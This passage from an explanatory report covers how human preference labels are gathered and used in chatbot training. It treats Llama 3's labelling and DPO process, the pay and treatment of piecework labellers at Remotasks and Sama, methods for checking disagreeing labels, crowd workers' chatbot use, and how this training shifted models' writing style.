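A year later, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta described a similar process with six rounds of training and several changes to the labellers' work. After choosing an answer, labellers could now improve it by editing it or telling the model what to fix. Some tasks therefore produced three ranked answers, with the edited one first, the original choice second and the rejected answer last.

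Meta also limited the training to pairs in which labellers had called one answer "better" or "significantly better", so it paid for many comparisons that it didn't use for this purpose.

Meta also changed how it used the comparisons in training. It adopted direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model directly on pairs of answers, making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO doesn't need a reward model to score new answers. Meta used mainly the latest comparisons for DPO, since they came from models most like the one it was training. It still trained a reward model on suitable comparisons from every round, and used it to select demonstrations.

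By this point models wrote most of the demonstrations. The latest model typically produced between 10 and 30 answers to a prompt written by a labeller, and the reward model picked the best one for training. Labellers still influenced the result through their prompts and through their preferences, which the reward model had learned.

The amount of human writing varied by subject. People supplied only 2.4% of the demonstration data for languages other than English. Meta generated more than 2.7 million programming examples and could check many of them by running the code. It also relied mostly on models for questions about very long documents, because reading them was too slow and tedious for labellers.

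Meta relied more on people to teach Llama 3 to use tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. A model might search, read the results and do a calculation before replying, and it could go wrong at any step. Labellers therefore compared two versions of each message rather than two finished answers. If both versions had serious problems, the labeller corrected one, and the conversation continued from there. Labellers began with single requests and moved on to tasks with several steps, including analysing data in files.

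## Pay and conditions of piecework labellers, 2017 to 2024

In 2020, OpenAI paid an hourly rate to the people who compared summaries for it. Remotasks, a platform that Scale launched in 2017 and used for much of its driving data, usually paid by the task. In 2023, Remotasks said on its website that it had more than 240,000 "taskers". Scale first recruited them in the Philippines and Kenya, where many people speak English and wages are low, and expanded to Venezuela in 2019.

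Under piecework, the customer pays only for finished labels. Labellers are not paid for the extra time when a task takes longer than expected, for time spent waiting for tasks, or for work that a reviewer rejects.

### From sign-up to payout

A new tasker opened an account, worked through training material and then took whatever tasks the platform offered. NTV Kenya's *Remotasks users in Kenya unable to access online gig site* (2024) quotes the platform's promise to pay "per accepted task", with the amount depending on complexity. Taskers therefore earned nothing directly for the time they spent on training.

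For MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022), the reporter Andrea Paola Hernández tried the work from an account in Venezuela. The instructions ran to many pages of technical detail, and the platform seemed to send users back to them after three mistakes. Scale said a timer at the top of the screen measured inactivity, so that the platform could offer abandoned tasks to someone else. After two hours, including a tutorial and 20 tasks priced at a penny each, Hernández had earned 11 cents. A beginner's first session is a poor guide to experienced workers' earnings, and Scale put the Venezuelan average at a little over 90 cents an hour.

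Filipino taskers described several levels of review for each finished project, ending with teams in the United States. If a reviewer rejected the work, the tasker might have to redo it, accept as little as 2% of the price, or get nothing. Tan and Cabato (2023) reported this in their Washington Post investigation, *Behind the AI boom, an army of workers in ‘digital sweatshops’*.

Remotasks itself judged taskers' work, and its terms allowed it to withhold payment or close an account over work it considered inaccurate. Jonas Valente, an Oxford researcher, told the Post that this let Scale sell high-quality data while individual taskers carried much of the cost of ensuring the quality.

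Remotasks paid workers on Thursdays through PayPal, though in Venezuela it switched at one point to AirTM, a digital wallet that handled the local currency better. Workers on other platforms also had trouble getting their money out. *Data Work in Egypt* cites an Egyptian worker who said that Clickworker held payments for 39 days before sending them to PayPal, and that the money then reached the worker's card only at the start of the next month. A large share of the workers in that study had earned less than $10 in three months.

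### What a piece rate comes to per hour

Suppose a task pays 50 cents and takes 15 minutes, which looks like $2 an hour. In one week a labeller completes 40 tasks, but reviewers reject six of them. The labeller also spends four hours waiting for tasks and two hours on training, and pays $1 to withdraw the money. Each row of the table takes one more of these factors into account.

| | Earnings | Hours | Earnings per hour |
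|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, all accepted | $20 | 10 | $2.00 |
| Six tasks rejected | $17 | 10 | $1.70 |
| Four hours of waiting | $17 | 14 | $1.21 |
| Two hours of training | $17 | 16 | $1.06 |
| $1 withdrawal fee | $16 | 16 | $1.00 |

Each cost is modest, but together they halve the rate. A platform that counts only time spent on tasks and a labeller who counts the whole day at the screen can give very different figures for hourly pay without either being dishonest. MIT Technology Review doesn't report which hours Scale's 90-cent average covered.

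Actual unpaid time can be longer than in this example. Fairwork (2023), a research project based in Oxford and Berlin that rates online work platforms, cites its earlier finding that workers spent an average of more than 8.5 unpaid hours a week looking for tasks, taking tests and dealing with clients. About a third had completed a task without being paid. That survey also covered freelance sites where people sell design or translation, so it doesn't measure labelling alone. Global Labour University (2024) reports that some people in Venezuela spent more than 12 to 15 hours a day, seven days a week, working or waiting for jobs to appear.

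### The Philippines

Former employees told Tan and Cabato that at least 10,000 Filipinos worked on Remotasks. Many were in Cagayan de Oro, a city on the southern island of Mindanao, where a company Scale had set up rented at least seven workplaces. In one narrow five-storey building, some 900 taskers worked in shifts. They were still freelancers, so they could not claim the minimum wage that employees could.

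The reporters interviewed 36 current and former taskers, and all but two said Remotasks had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for finished work. One spent four hours on a task priced at $2 and received 30 cents. Another expected $50 for three days' work and got $12. A third had earned more than $150 when Remotasks closed the account, and never received the money. Taskers said they sometimes earned more than the local minimum wage, which ranged from $6 to $10 a day, but often earned far less.

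The 36 people interviewed were not a representative sample of the 10,000, and those with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. But Tan and Cabato also read Remotasks' internal messages, in which supervisors commonly announced late or missing payments, sometimes several times in a month on one project. These messages are hard to reconcile with Scale spokesperson Anna Franko's description of delays as "exceedingly rare".

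Taskers remembered making as much as $200 in a week before rates fell sharply in 2021, around the time Remotasks expanded in India and Venezuela. A former employee of Scale's Philippine company said that some projects went from $10 a task to less than a cent, though the tasks may have changed in size, so the two rates may not be for the same amount of work. The owner of an outsourcing firm that had worked with the company blamed the fall on competition between countries.

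Joseph, a tasker, said Remotasks locked his account the day after he confronted a supervisor about unpaid tasks. Franko said there were several channels for questions, including specialists who reviewed pay disputes, but the former employee said staff knew that requests to the help centre "went nowhere".

### Venezuela and Remotasks Plus

Venezuela had many educated people with internet access and, after its economy collapsed, very little work for them. By mid-2018 about 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with two of Scale's competitors, Hive Micro and Spare5, and made up three quarters of their workforces. Uber then bought Spare5's owner and restricted access to the platform, and many of its labellers moved to Scale's platform, Remotasks. According to MIT Technology Review, Scale's executives wanted to make Venezuela a hub for lidar labelling.

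In early 2020 Scale tried an alternative to piecework there called Remotasks Plus, which offered invited taskers a minimum hourly wage, bonuses and more training. In principle, hourly pay removes the penalty for slow tasks, but Scale decided which hours counted, and workers said it undercounted them. A few months into the programme, Scale stopped paying for anything beyond 60 hours a week. It cut bonuses at the start of 2021 and closed the programme that April, telling workers it had been an experiment.

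Remotasks gave researchers the programme's records of hours, quality, bonuses and payments for every participant, which are better evidence of how it was run than interviews alone. Posada, Quijano and Tubaro found in *How do platforms pay data workers?* that the programme was attractive by local standards. The workforce grew steadily through 2020, and many people turned a side job into their main source of income, though a few contributors did most of the work. The rules for bonuses, penalties and extra hours were often unclear, and worsening conditions were one reason participation fell in 2021.

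Many workers told MIT Technology Review that they never received their last payment. Scale said its records showed no outstanding payments or pay-related enquiries from the programme, but one worker had screenshots of a dispute that customer service had marked as resolved after eight months without paying her.

Taskers in North Africa reported similar trouble. Their pay fell by more than a third within months, and screenshots showed that some had negative balances, apparently owing Scale money. When a group resisted the cuts, Scale threatened to ban anyone who took part in "revolutions and protests". The company said it had brought the project's rates into line with those of similar projects. It added that it set pay by project, not by country, and that software bugs had in rare cases displayed wrong estimates.

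### Fairwork's scores

Fairwork rates platforms on pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation. Each of these five principles is worth two points, and a platform can earn the second only if it has earned the first. The researchers read contracts and policies, question managers if the company cooperates, and survey workers.

Fairwork gave Remotasks 1 out of 10 in 2023, for measures to limit overwork and excessive competition between workers. In the next round, Fairwork (2025) gave it a second point for reducing health and safety risks. Remotasks still had no points for pay, contracts, management or representation. Amazon's Mechanical Turk scored 0 that year and Appen scored 3, while three platforms scored 8.

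Fairwork withholds a point when it finds too little evidence that a platform meets a standard, so a missing point doesn't prove that the platform broke the standard. The scores also depend heavily on written policy. Elharefa, an Egyptian freelance platform, rose from 1 to 8 after making 14 changes to its terms of service. Such changes can give workers new rights, but the rise in score doesn't show how much conditions improved. Remotasks's low scores matter mostly as support for the press investigations, since Fairwork also couldn't find a reliable system for paying workers on time and in full.

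### The 2024 closures

In March 2024 Remotasks cut off workers in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan. Many found out when they tried to log in and saw a message that the service was unavailable in their location. Remotasks also blocked new sign-ups in India, Poland, Thailand, Vietnam and elsewhere. According to the journalist Jon Gold's summary of an investigation by the news site Rest of World, Scale attributed the closures to "enhanced security protocols" and the lack of warning to an administrative error.

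Kenyan taskers reported losing access to their money earlier. *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers* (Okinyi, 2024) collects accounts from Okinyi's fellow taskers. They said that in December 2023 AirTM told them it was investigating money from Remotasks and stopped them withdrawing it. According to them, AirTM later froze their accounts, said they had obtained the money improperly, and returned it to Remotasks. One tasker could no longer pay rent and moved in with a friend, and another needed the money for a sick child's medical bills. Okinyi campaigns for data workers and had lost access too, so these accounts give only one side of the dispute.

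Scale later gave the news agency AFP a different explanation, reported in Rojas's *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*. The company said that it had reduced its presence in Kenya, closed accounts for breaking its rules, and paid for all completed tasks. Rule-breaking could explain why it closed particular accounts, but not why it turned away everyone in a country. The two sides' claims about pay may be easier to reconcile, because Remotasks could have recorded a payment as complete before AirTM sent the money back, leaving the worker unpaid.

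### Sama and OpenAI's safety filter

The best-known case of low-paid labelling for a chatbot began in late 2021, when OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total. Sama, a San Francisco company, employed labellers in Kenya and marketed itself as an ethical vendor. About three dozen workers read passages describing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, and labelled them by type. They were not paid by the piece, and Remotasks was not involved.

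OpenAI used the labels to train a detector for toxic text, which it eventually built into ChatGPT to catch such text before it reached users. The labels also helped OpenAI remove toxic material from training data. The Sama workers did not write model answers or choose between them for this project, so their work was not the preference labelling that taught ChatGPT how to reply.

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, a Time investigation (Perrigo, 2023), drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviews with four of the workers. OpenAI's contracts set a price of $12.50 an hour. The most junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, had a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material. After tax they took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, depending on whether they met their targets. Senior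 staff who checked their work could make up to $2 an hour. Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour.

Sama disputed several of the findings.

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers had only group sessions | Individual and group sessions, available at any time |

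Workers had roughly two to four minutes for each passage, by their own figures, and passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Sama would not say which jobs paid near the top of its range. It said that the $12.50 also covered premises, benefits, managers and quality checks. Because of these costs, the gap between the contract price and the wages was not all profit, but Perrigo's figures don't show how much of it was.

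All four workers said that the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a graphic account of sexual abuse, and called the work torture. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support, and that OpenAI had set no productivity targets. It said it had understood that workers could get individual counselling, that their exposure to explicit content would be limited, and that they could refuse any of the work without penalty.

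The labels also required difficult judgements. One worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story in which a victim's consent becomes ambiguous counted as sexual violence, but the document containing the question records no answer.

In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot, collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI. It delivered 1,400, some of which were listed in a billing document under OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images, blamed a miscommunication, and said it had not opened them. Sama said instructions mentioning illegal categories had arrived only after work began. It ended the pilot, then ended all its work for OpenAI eight months early. But four employees said managers had told them the reason was bad publicity from an earlier Time article about Sama's work for Facebook.

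Ending the contracts spared the workers further exposure to the material, but most moved to lower-paid projects without the monthly bonus, and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled that when managers said they wanted to protect staff, the workers replied that the job had allowed them to provide for their families.

### Local wages, flexibility and alternatives

Defenders of the industry argue that people choose piecework because their other options are worse. Mike Volpi of Index Ventures, one of Scale's investors, said in 2019 that labelling data in an air-conditioned internet café was a better job than pulling a rickshaw. Scale has said that it works with the Global Living Wage Coalition, reviews pay every quarter, and pays at least the local minimum wage.

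In Venezuela, labelling seems to have paid far more than the legal minimum wage but still too little to live on. Data workers interviewed for *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) made about $20 a week on average, or about $87 a month, when the minimum wage was, by their account, around $1 a month. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) gives an average Venezuelan wage of $138 a month and reports that even this could not pay for a household's basic food. The figures come from different years, so the comparison is rough. In the Philippines, where the minimum wage was higher, many taskers said they often earned less than the minimum.

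Some labellers benefited from the flexibility. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan engineering graduate living in Colombia, began working full time on Appen after she was diagnosed with acute diabetes. She earned about as much as at a call centre and could rest at home. Then tasks became scarce. By 2022 she kept a browser alarm on overnight to wake her when a task appeared, and went for walks only at weekends because she had once missed a $100 task while out. Some weeks she made $6 to $8, less than the $10 minimum for a withdrawal. She was still grateful, and told MIT Technology Review that she had survived because of the platform.

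*From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025) describes a Remotasks worker in Caracas who logged on at 4 a.m. because the tasks could be gone 15 minutes later, and who kept checking for more between caring for a child and an elderly mother. Mushro calls this pattern the "flexibility paradox". In a survey of 30 Latin American labellers, half said they were paid only sometimes or infrequently. The sample is small and made up of volunteers, but Mushro works for a labelling company, Sapien, so has no obvious reason to make the industry look bad.

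Workers' lack of alternatives is the strongest part of the defence, and also explains why they put up with poor treatment. Platform data work was the main source of income for three quarters of the Venezuelan data workers in the 2025 study. A Filipino tasker called Paul told Tan and Cabato in July 2023 that he had decided to quit, but he was still on Remotasks a month later because he didn't know where else to go. Closing a platform can hurt the people it underpaid, as it did in Kenya.

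None of this justifies failing to pay an agreed price. If a platform offers $2 for a task and pays 30 cents for acceptable work, it has underpaid the worker, whatever the local minimum wage. The most damaging evidence against Remotasks concerns such underpayment, unexplained rejections and closed accounts. Scale could have fixed these problems without raising its rates.

Vendors find it harder to raise pay when competitors can recruit in poorer countries, but their customers can set a minimum rate. Anthropic told AFP that it requires its data labellers to be paid at least $16 an hour.

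In May 2026, Scale published totals for its first ten years, which Droege put at 15 billion human decisions and more than $1 billion paid to contributors. That averages about 7 cents a decision, but it can't be converted into an hourly wage because Scale doesn't say how many hours the decisions took. Nor does it say how many people made them or what counts as a decision. The average also combines tasks that paid pennies with specialist work at $30 to $50 an hour. Outlier's freelancers had received hundreds of millions of dollars by late 2024, so a large part of the $1 billion probably did not go to the people who labelled street scenes on Remotasks.

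## Checking quality when there is no single right answer

A reviewer can check two labellers' boxes around the same car against the photo, but may have no such reference for their preferences between two chatbot answers. One request in MultiPref, a public set of about 10,000 comparisons, was "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One answer discussed the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Labellers disagreed about which was better, and neither choice is a mistake. A gold task based on this pair would only test whether labellers share the taste of whoever wrote the answer key.

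Such splits are common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined MultiPref and a similar dataset called HelpSteer2, counting a pair as divided if labellers preferred different answers, unless every preference was slight. By this measure, labellers were divided on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

The team then read samples of the divided pairs and noted the likely reasons for the disagreement, often several for one pair. Length was a likely reason in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Errors in the answers, which some labellers may have missed or thought unimportant, were a likely reason in only 14% and 24%, respectively. Identifying these reasons also takes judgement, and when three of the researchers sorted the same examples, their kappa (agreement beyond chance) was a little under 0.6.

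### Four causes of disagreement

| Cause | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A labeller changes their choice when the same item comes back | Feedback and retraining, or removal if it continues |
| Unclear instructions | Careful labellers split on the same kind of item | Rewrite the instructions and label those items again |
| Missing expertise | General labellers agree with each other but not with specialists | Hire specialists, or pay for time to check facts |
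| Taste or values | Careful labellers understand each other's reasons and still disagree | Keep every label, or decide openly whose preference to follow |

A team can check for carelessness by showing labellers the same item twice, some time apart. Someone who clicks at random on a two-way choice will repeat the first answer only half the time. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which just 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported such a check. The check doesn't catch every shortcut, because a labeller who always picks the longer answer will pass.

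When a user's request is unclear, better instructions to labellers won't help much. One HelpSteer2 prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One model described itself as a reliable server, and the other displayed a command line and waited. Labellers could only guess which the user wanted. Harvey and colleagues treat missing information in the data as a separate problem, and suggest reworking or removing such items.

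The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends fact-checking and expert labels where labellers lack expertise and tend to prefer fluent wrong answers. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes a test on 209 pairs of answers, in which labellers could choose either answer or call them equal. Highly educated in-house labellers with several rounds of training agreed with an AI judge 64% of the time, compared with 44% for labellers hired from the general public. The two groups judged differently, but the test doesn't show that the trained group was right more often, because the AI judge could itself be wrong.

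Differences in taste are the hardest to handle. Harvey and colleagues suggest clearer instructions here as well, which in practice means telling labellers whose taste to apply. This works for a company that wants its chatbot to have a consistent style, but a researcher who wants to know what people prefer will get labels that mostly reflect the instructions.

Harvey and colleagues based their advice on 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers in North America. Their main argument is that labelling is a form of measurement and that agreement alone can't show whether labels measure the right thing. They didn't test whether teams that sort disagreements by cause end up with better labels.

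### How far majority votes help

Some comparisons do have a right answer, for example when only one of two chatbot answers gets a sum right. Suppose each labeller chooses correctly 73% of the time. The table shows how often the majority is right under three assumptions about labellers' mistakes. In the middle column, the wrong answer in one comparison in five is so convincing that everyone chooses it, and labellers make independent mistakes on the other comparisons.

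| Labellers | Independent mistakes | Everyone is fooled on a fifth of items | Everyone always makes the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | 82% | 78% | 73% |
| 5 | 87% | 80% | 73% |

If labellers made mistakes independently, a large enough panel would get almost everything right. In the middle column, no number of votes can raise accuracy above 80%. Buyers usually don't know which column describes their labellers, and they can't work it out from a high kappa score.

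When a question has no right answer, extra votes can still show how widely a preference is shared. Five votes on the necklace question give a better idea of how many people like long answers, but they don't help find the correct length, because there isn't one.

### The Dawid-Skene method

A majority vote counts a careful labeller and a careless one equally. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to weight the votes without an answer key, by estimating the labellers' reliability and the right labels together:

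1. Take the majority's choice on each item as a first guess at the right label.
2. Compare each labeller's choices with these guesses to estimate how often that labeller is right. The full method does this separately for each label, since someone may catch every toxic passage but also flag harmless ones.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label, giving reliable labellers more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

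Suppose that one labeller is right 95% of the time and chooses A, while two others are each right 60% of the time and choose B. If A and B were equally likely to begin with, step 3 gives:

odds that A is right = (0.95 / 0.05) × (0.40 / 0.60) × (0.40 / 0.60) = 8.4

This is a probability of 89%, so the method picks A even though the majority chose B. Someone who clicks at random is right half the time, so their answers don't change the odds. Someone who is right only 10% of the time is as informative as someone who is right 90% of the time, because the method reverses their choices.

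The method can fail when a minority is right, because it measures reliability by agreement with the other labellers. Suppose three labellers always choose the longer answer and two check the facts, and the longer answer is wrong in 30 pairs out of 100. The three form the majority on every pair. Step 2 then rates the three as right 100% of the time and the fact-checkers 70%, so the next round gives the fact-checkers even less influence. Adding some pairs with expert answers can correct this, but only if the longer answer is wrong in some of them.

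On questions of taste, the method would similarly rate a labeller with consistent but unusual preferences as unreliable. It also needs several labels on many items. OpenAI had most of InstructGPT's comparisons labelled only once, so the method would have had little to compare.

### What disagreement can reveal

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) studies differences between people. The team recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who had 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants could talk about anything, about their values, or about something controversial where they lived. They rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the team didn't tell them what made a reply good. To stop length from dominating the ratings, the team told the models to use no more than 50 words.

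Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were in a model, from 0 to 100. Average ratings for factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were all between 86 and 89, and most people's answers were close to the average. The average rating for reflecting the participant's values was 54, with answers spread across the scale. A single standard may therefore work fairly well for accuracy but not for values.

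PRISM can't show directly how often two people disagree about the same reply, because each participant rated their own conversations. All of the participants spoke English, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. The qualities they called important in the survey were only weakly related to their reasons for choosing replies, so asking people about their values can't replace watching them choose.

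Disagreement can also come from labellers' stable habits. Researchers call differences between labellers "human label variation" when they want to study them rather than remove them. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, used a dataset in which four people judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each choice. The team trained a program to recognise the labellers. It identified the right person 57% of the time from a single label and explanation, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96% of the time from groups of 50.

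The program was partly recognising writing style, since one labeller wrote longer explanations than the others. But the labellers also used the three labels at different rates. This is good evidence that much of the variation isn't random, though a labeller can be consistent and still label badly.

Combining labels into one verdict hides this variation. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that when several answers are acceptable, how a developer combines the labels determines which views the model can learn. Zhang and colleagues combined the 1-to-5 scores for each answer in HelpSteer2 into a single score, then trained a reward model on the results. The model favoured one answer almost as strongly when labellers were split as when they agreed. It predicted an average gap of 1.34 points between two answers when some labellers strongly preferred one and some the other, compared with 1.57 when labellers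 agreed on the better one.

Training on every label separately didn't solve the problem in these tests, even though it lets the usual formula reflect disagreement between labellers. A reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, instead of a single number, did better. It scored 0.16 higher at telling pairs of answers that divided labellers from pairs they agreed on, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A developer could use such a model to find requests where a chatbot should ask what the user wants.

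### Rater state bias

Working conditions might also push many labellers' judgements in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people under sustained strain, perhaps from reading about abuse or self-harm, may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. The paper contains a mathematical argument for this hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no new data from labellers.

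The argument starts with a simple product:

shift in the overall preference = share of labels affected × shift in those labels

If strain affects 20% of the labels and makes a comforting reply 15 percentage points more likely to win in those labels, the overall shift is 0.20 × 0.15 = 3 percentage points. Two replies that would have split labellers 50-50 now split them 53-47 in favour of the comforting one, and a reward model that fits this split exactly scores the comforting reply ln(0.53 / 0.47) = 0.12 higher.

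Training the language model can magnify this small gap. In the ideal case, it multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by e^(gap / β), where β sets the penalty for drifting from the original model. With a β of 0.05, the odds increase about 11-fold. The real effect depends on how the developer trains the model and what else the reward model scores highly.

Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove the shift. If labellers who work together also tend to make similar choices, extra labels add less information than their number suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with 1,000 labellers in groups of 200. If the correlation within each group is 0.1, the 1,000 labellers provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured this correlation for preference labelling, so the 48 is only an example.

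The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from people who moderate content or label it for safety, like the Sama workers in Kenya. It is unknown whether labellers who compare chatbot answers experience similar strain, or whether it changes their choices. A vendor could check whether labellers' preferences drift during a shift or after a run of distressing prompts, comparing only judgements made on similar topics, with the same model and the same instructions. A chatbot's warmth would not by itself show that strain had affected the labels, because its developer may have wanted it to be warm.

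### Shared accounts, false locations and chatbot answers

Every check so far assumes that the person who signed up is doing the work. But people can share or rent accounts, hide their location to get work reserved for another country, or hand the task to a chatbot.

Closely related internet addresses may mean that one person is running several accounts. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a site for recruiting research participants. On both sites they accepted only people in the United States with approval rates above 98%. Of the 49 Mechanical Turk participants, 20 had closely related addresses, compared with none of the 50 on Prolific.

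*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gives the best-known estimate of chatbot use by crowd workers. It is the Swiss study that The Next Web cited when Amazon closed Mechanical Turk. The researchers paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 for each summary of a medical abstract, and trained a program to distinguish human summaries from ChatGPT's. The program classed 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as machine-written, or 15 (33%) at a stricter setting. With so few summaries, the 46% figure has a margin of error of 15 percentage points either way. The researchers also chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot.

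A few weeks later, a larger team including the same researchers found that the rate of chatbot use on Prolific was about a third. In a follow-up with 720 workers, described in Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, they told some workers not to use chatbots and showed them the text as an image, which made it harder to copy. Together these measures cut the estimated rate from 28% to 16%. But the ban also led workers to leave more of the key terms out of the summaries they apparently wrote themselves.

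Newer estimates range even more widely. In 2025, Xu and Malkin suspected 84% of their Mechanical Turk participants of using a chatbot, but only 8% of those on Prolific. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* looked for programs answering surveys with no person involved. It found them in 11% to 16% of Mechanical Turk responses and no more than 1% on the other nine platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) points out that Prolific paid for that study and built the detection tool it used.

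The largest study, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), used chat records rather than guessing from the text. It compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with the times of their 712,930 submissions, made between December 2022 and February 2026. All the workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, and 68% had used it on a study at least once. But they had used it for only 1% of their submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted ones. About three quarters of the workers also used other chatbots, which the team couldn't track, so the true rate may be higher.

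These results are compatible, because a person may use a chatbot to summarise a medical abstract and still answer hundreds of opinion surveys unaided. None of the studies measured paid labelling for AI developers, where the work and rules differ.

Evidence from that work comes mostly from reporting. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to contractors on OpenAI projects. One said that companies dismiss people for using AI "all the time". Mercor, which employs some of the contractors, said that its contracts ban the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, described choosing answers at random or picking the worst one to sabotage the training.

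Chatbot use is especially hard to spot in preference comparisons. If a labeller asks another model which answer is better, the platform receives only a click. Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of the assisted submissions included a choice, a rating or another fixed type of answer, but Prolific's detector checks only free text.

### The cost of false accusations

General tools for detecting AI-written text are unreliable. When Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West tested one called GPTZero on ten summaries by ChatGPT, it detected six. An internal document that Cox obtained forbids reviewers on OpenAI projects to use such tools. Reviewers instead look for signs of AI use, such as repeated words, too many dashes and very fast work.

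These signs can also be misleading. In a survey by Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed chatbot text in their data named unusual speed as a sign. But in Xu and Malkin's study, the people suspected of using chatbots took a median of ten minutes over the survey, compared with six for everyone else, though this difference could be due to chance. Pasting is a better clue, but nearly a third of responses in their main tests involved some copying or pasting. Xu and Malkin therefore flagged only people who admitted using a chatbot or who showed a combination of actions, such as copying a question and then pasting in a long answer from elsewhere.

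When cheating is rare, even a fairly accurate test can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a company runs a test on 10,000 answers, and the test catches 90% of chatbot answers but wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If fewer than 500 of the answers came from chatbots, most of the flagged answers would be human.

| Answers written by a chatbot | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
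|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 85% |
| 30% | 2,700 | 350 | 11% |

A worker who is wrongly flagged may lose the pay for a task or their account, and the buyer loses good data. Of the 44 researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues, 17 had rejected work they found suspicious and 17 had blocked workers. The document Cox obtained tells reviewers not to explain why they suspect someone, because an explanation would help cheats avoid detection. Without one, however, an honest worker has no specific accusation to answer.

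Overlooking chatbot use is also a problem. Researchers on Prolific approved 99.6% of the chatbot-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, including all 60 where the instructions clearly banned AI and a payment decision was on record. Sehgal's team recommends looking at each worker's record across many studies, since a few people submit most of the assisted work. Leaving out the top 5% of workers by chatbot use would have cut the rate of assisted submissions from 1% to 0.4%. A longer record also gives a company evidence to show a worker before it closes their account.

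## What raters' preferences did to the way chatbots write

People sometimes say that human feedback makes chatbots "sound human". They may mean that a chatbot takes turns and answers questions, that its prose resembles human writing, or that it can pass for a person.

Labellers clearly helped with conversation, since InstructGPT answered requests that GPT-3 only continued. But they rewarded the manner of a helpful assistant, and Anthropic's guidelines ruled out posing as a person. On the other two meanings, most of the evidence suggests that labellers did not help.

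### Model prose and human prose

For *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues collected 12,000 human texts, including news, fiction, academic writing and television scripts. They gave six language models about 500 words of each text and asked for 500 more in the same style. They then compared the models' text with what the human author had written next, using 66 features of grammar and style.

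Meta's two base models used these features at rates close to human ones, but the versions Meta trained further to follow instructions did not, and neither did OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o used present participial clauses, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring", 5.3 times as often as people did. It used nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", about twice as often. It also used the word "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did, and in 23% of its texts.

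A simple statistical classifier could distinguish the instruction-trained models' text from human text more than 90% of the time, compared with about 75% for the base models. A more complex classifier did better on the base models too, so their imitation of human writing was far from perfect. The base models also tended to repeat themselves, and one used the name "Deborah" 308 times in a single text.

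The further training therefore made the prose less like human prose. The study can't show how much of this came from labellers' preferences, because the training also included demonstrations. Models wrote most of those demonstrations for Llama 3, the family that Reinhart and colleagues tested.

Later work found similar differences. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written with language models contained half as many pronouns as essays people wrote themselves, and a third more adjectives. Even when the models made only minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that people use a larger vocabulary and vary their phrases more than language models do.

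### Passing for a person

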